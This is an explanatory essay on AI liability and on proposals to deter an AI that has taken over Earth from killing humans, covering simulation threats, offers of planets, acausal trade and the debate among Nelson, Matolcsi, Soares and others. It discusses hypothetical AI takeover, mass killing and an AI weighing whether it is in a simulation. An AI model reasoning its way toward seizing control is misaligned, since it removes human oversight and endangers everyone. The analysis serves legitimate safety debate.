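Near-miss damages are only a proposal in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill in July that would make developers of the most advanced AIs strictly liable. Victims could sue alone or as a group for up to six years after discovering their injury, and state attorneys general could seek penalties. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to shift their damages to others or keep victims out of court. No legislature has to adopt it. Strict liability without Weil's punitive damages would also make developers pay only for harm that had already happened.

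Weil has developed the insurance part of his plan further. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which he would propose requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, arguing that the ban would leave developers largely unaccountable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

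Courts have begun to hear claims about AI, but over much smaller harms. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what it owed. The case concerned one user's death, and the court did not have to consider whether the chatbot could have caused a wider disaster.

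## Reward or punishment from outside the conflict

Suppose an AI has taken control of the Earth and is about to kill everyone, and no other AI objects. No plaintiff would survive to sue it, and no other AI would strike on humans' behalf, so nobody on Earth would retaliate. Some writers think that agents elsewhere could still give it a reason not to kill everyone, even though they could never reach it or communicate with it.

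### Nelson's simulated AIs

Rolf Nelson proposed this on a mailing list in 2007 and developed it on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He suggested that people promise now, before they know whether they will keep control of the most powerful AIs, to simulate hostile AIs if they do. Each simulated AI would run in an artificial world that it could not tell from a real one, with the same goals as a real hostile AI and seeing the same things. The people running the simulation would let it achieve its goal if it spared the simulated humans, and switch it off if it tried to kill them.

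A real hostile AI that had read about this promise would have to wonder whether its own world was a simulation. In one of Nelson's examples, an AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the real world without regard for humans, and 0.999 if it lets them live as they like. If it attacks simulated humans, it gets nothing. Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation. Attacking then gives it an average reward of 1 − p, while sparing humans gives it 0.999 whether or not it is in a simulation. It does better to spare them if p is more than one in a thousand.

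The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case in 2004, in which a villain called Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell which of the two he is, so Elga concluded that he should surrender, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not surrender.

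Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but might be worth trying, given the stakes. The AI might kill everyone before it thought about simulations, or its designers might have built it to believe that its world was real. It might care only about things outside any simulation. It might also have a fixed goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would help it.

### Offers instead of threats

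Nelson's plan combined a reward with a punishment. Later writers distinguish the two more carefully. A threat is a plan to make someone worse off than if you had left them alone, unless they do what you want. Carrying it out usually leaves you worse off too. An offer leaves someone better off if they accept and no worse off if they refuse.

Most writers on the subject now prefer offers to threats. Nate Soares argues that a sensible AI would ignore this kind of threat, since an AI known to give in would attract more of them. Carrying out a failed threat would also gain humans nothing, as with the farmer who considered burning a robber's barns. A moral objection is that a simulated AI might be able to suffer, and humans would have created it partly to punish it.

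David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tries to rely on offers alone. His plan works as follows:

1. Humans who have kept control of AI run many simulations of societies that are about to build one.
2. When an AI takes over a simulated world, they watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
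3. It has to make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. The humans then reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. An AI that refuses gets, at best, a computer to run on.

If its world is real, the AI has given up one planet and can still take the rest of the universe. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore accept if it thinks there is more than a one in 11 chance that it is in a simulation. At exactly one in 11, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 10/11 of a planet. A larger reward would lower that threshold.

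It can still be unclear whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of an AI that cares only about surviving if it handed power to a successor that served humans. If it merely spared humans, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Matolcsi considers this an offer because the simulated AI would otherwise never have existed. But a real AI might judge its prospects by averaging over all its copies. The copies that humans switched off would then make it worse off, which Soares regards as a threat.

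### A bargain between parties who never meet

Matolcsi says his plan is basically acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate and can only predict each other. On AXRP, Daniel Filan gave the example of two people in different galaxies, each of whom can do something the other would value. Each works out that the other will help only if he helps too, so both help.

The parties here are humans who kept control of AI in one world and an AI that escaped control in another. The other world could be a distant part of the universe, or another branch of history if, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch.

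Suppose there are 100 such worlds, each with 1,000 units of resources. Humans keep control in one, and AIs take over the other 99. The humans are willing to spend 100 units, a tenth of what they have, on whatever the AIs want. Suppose also that the AIs all want the same thing and don't care which world it is in. Together, they should be willing to give up as much as 100 units in return, or about one unit each. Each AI would therefore spend up to 0.1% of its resources on sparing humans, which is roughly the 1% chance that humans keep control multiplied by the 10% of their resources they would spend.

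Soares objected that the AIs would want different things, and that the humans would struggle to guess what those were. This need not change the result. If the AIs had ten different goals, equally common, the humans could spend 10 units on each goal. About ten AIs would share each goal, so each AI could still give up about one unit. The humans would need to know roughly how common each goal was, which Matolcsi thinks they could learn by simulating how such AIs come about.

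Running more simulations does not give humans more resources to trade. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore humans. He thinks the share humans can get by trading depends on their chance of winning, however many simulations they run. Matolcsi largely agrees, but thinks a large number of simulations would help persuade an AI that did not reason in terms of such trades.

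Whether 0.1% is enough depends on how much the AI would lose by sparing humans. Matolcsi thinks it may lose more from delay than from giving up a planet, because the fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into factories. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the universe it could otherwise reach. For a loss of that size, 0.1% is 100,000 times more than necessary. But humans may be much less generous than the example assumes.

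| Share of their resources that humans pay | How often they must keep control to cover a year's delay |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 10 million worlds |
| One ten-thousandth | 1 in 10,000 worlds |
| One ten-millionth | 1 in 11 worlds |

Matolcsi expects that people could quite easily raise one ten-millionth, since many care a great deal about keeping their friends and families alive. If they gave no more than that, the bargain would work only if humans kept control fairly often.

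### Who would pay, and whether it would be us

Soares doubts that humans keep control often enough. He warns that someone who gives humans a 20% chance should not assume that they succeed in 20% of worlds. If a coin has already landed under a cup, you may think heads has a 50% chance, but you will see the same side every time you look. Humanity may likewise be so far from solving the problem that it fails in almost every world that starts out like ours. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humans would keep control in about one world in 38 billion trillion. Even if they gave up everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for the other worlds. Soares chose 75 to illustrate when humans would have too little to offer, not as an estimate.

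Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that chance affects who is born, who falls ill and who does useful work. The outcome can't be that fixed if one person's work on AI safety can noticeably change the odds, as Soares's career suggests he believes. Matolcsi also thinks the rescuers could come from a world whose history split from ours 200 years ago. Soares answered that such distant rescuers would have far more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

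Greenblatt suggested that aliens might pay too, in a kind of mutual insurance among naturally evolved species. Soares expects the premiums to be high because the members would tend to fail for the same reasons. The AI might also get better offers from others who want the Earth for something else.

Even if somebody did reward the AI, Soares doubts that we would be the ones bargaining. He compares us to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child's good intentions do not save her. Matolcsi thinks we are more closely connected to the people giving the reward, because they may include other versions of us who reach the same decision for the same reasons. The disagreement matters in practice because a promise made today achieves something only if it gives the AI evidence of what those people will do.

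While working out the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, Soares later conceded that an AI should take the simulators' offer if their simulations were convincing enough, and that he had been wrong to think the simulators could not aim their offers at the right AIs. But he still finds it simpler to imagine aliens buying humans from the AI. He expects such buyers to have their own purposes, so he thinks the future is likely to be weird rather than nice.

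The payment also has a credibility problem. Humans who have kept control will already be safe, so giving away planets will not make them safer. Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that nothing people do now can bind them later, and compared their promise to a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich man might well honour such a vow if it cost him a hundred-millionth of his money. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that an AI unsure about the promise might put the chance of payment at one half and still accept, though the humans would then have to offer about twice as much.

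They may also have moral reasons not to make the trade. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, giving up ten planets in one world to save a single planet in another is a bad deal. Matolcsi accepts this, but he would make the trade anyway because he does not want his friends and their children to die. He thinks a small number of like-minded people could provide enough planets.

### Agents who want the opposite

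Guive Assadi objected on AXRP that anyone can invent an agent with any preferences and then conclude that they have to trade with it. For every agent that rewards an AI for sparing humans, one can imagine another that rewards it for killing them. Assadi cites Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that tortures people who did not help create it, as an example of where this reasoning leads. He thinks it shows that bargaining with agents one knows nothing about makes no sense.

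Filan replied that some agents are more likely to exist than others. Beings that evolved by natural selection have something in common with us, so we can reason about what they might want. Few of them would evolve a wish to disrupt bargains like this, because it would not benefit them. Assadi answered that they would not need such a wish, since they might want something incompatible. He also thought that we can infer very little about what a being wants from the fact that it evolved.

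Opposing demands can remove an AI's incentive to spare humans even if they are not equally likely. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers would give it 10 planets for sparing humans, and an 80% chance that its world is real and sparing them would mean giving up one planet. On average, it gains 2 planets by sparing them and loses 0.8. Now suppose there is also a 15% chance that its simulators would give it 10 planets for killing humans, which leaves a 65% chance that its world is real. Sparing them is now worth 1.35 planets on average and killing them 1.5, so the AI does better by killing them. If the chance of the second kind of simulator were only 5%, sparing them would still be better.

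Filan's reply therefore helps only if agents who favour humans are sufficiently more likely than agents who want the opposite. Matolcsi thinks they are, because an AI on Earth would naturally suspect that anyone simulating Earth had origins there. He argues that human descendants would have at least as much reason to run such a simulation as a victorious AI would. Filan and Assadi both accept acausal trade when one party knows enough about the other to simulate it.

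### What the argument needs

The AI has no reason to spare anyone unless all of these assumptions hold:

- Humans, or others willing to pay for them, control enough resources across all the worlds to cover the AI's costs.
- They will pay even though they are already safe, and the AI can predict this.
- The AI either values what happens in other worlds or takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. If it wants only to fill the world in front of it with paperclips, and is sure that world is real, nobody elsewhere has anything to offer it.
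- Agents with opposite demands do not outbid those who favour humans.
- The AI wants something that humans can decently give it. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves fox-hunting, which might accept 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 planets of real ones. Some AIs might want only things that no decent person would provide.

The simulation version also requires simulated worlds that a young AI cannot recognize as artificial. Matolcsi thinks this is achievable, partly because the AI cannot know how much computing power exists outside its world. His rules also forbid the AI to investigate before it has committed to sparing humans.

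The AI has to consider all this in time, and some writers have tried to make sure it does. Alexey Turchin's open letter, *Message to Any Future AI*, includes Nelson's idea, and Matolcsi says he published his post mainly so that an AI might read it. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* quotes the physicist Stephen Holler, who thinks Turchin's letter could backfire, because an AI that believed humans were only code would have no compelling reason to spare them. That is a problem for proposals that rely on the AI caring about humans, but Matolcsi's offer requires it to care only about the planets.

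Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill many people first. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each death, but 10 planets are worth very little compared with the rest of the universe. He expects the AI would use nuclear weapons if they gave it a better chance of taking over before its rivals did.
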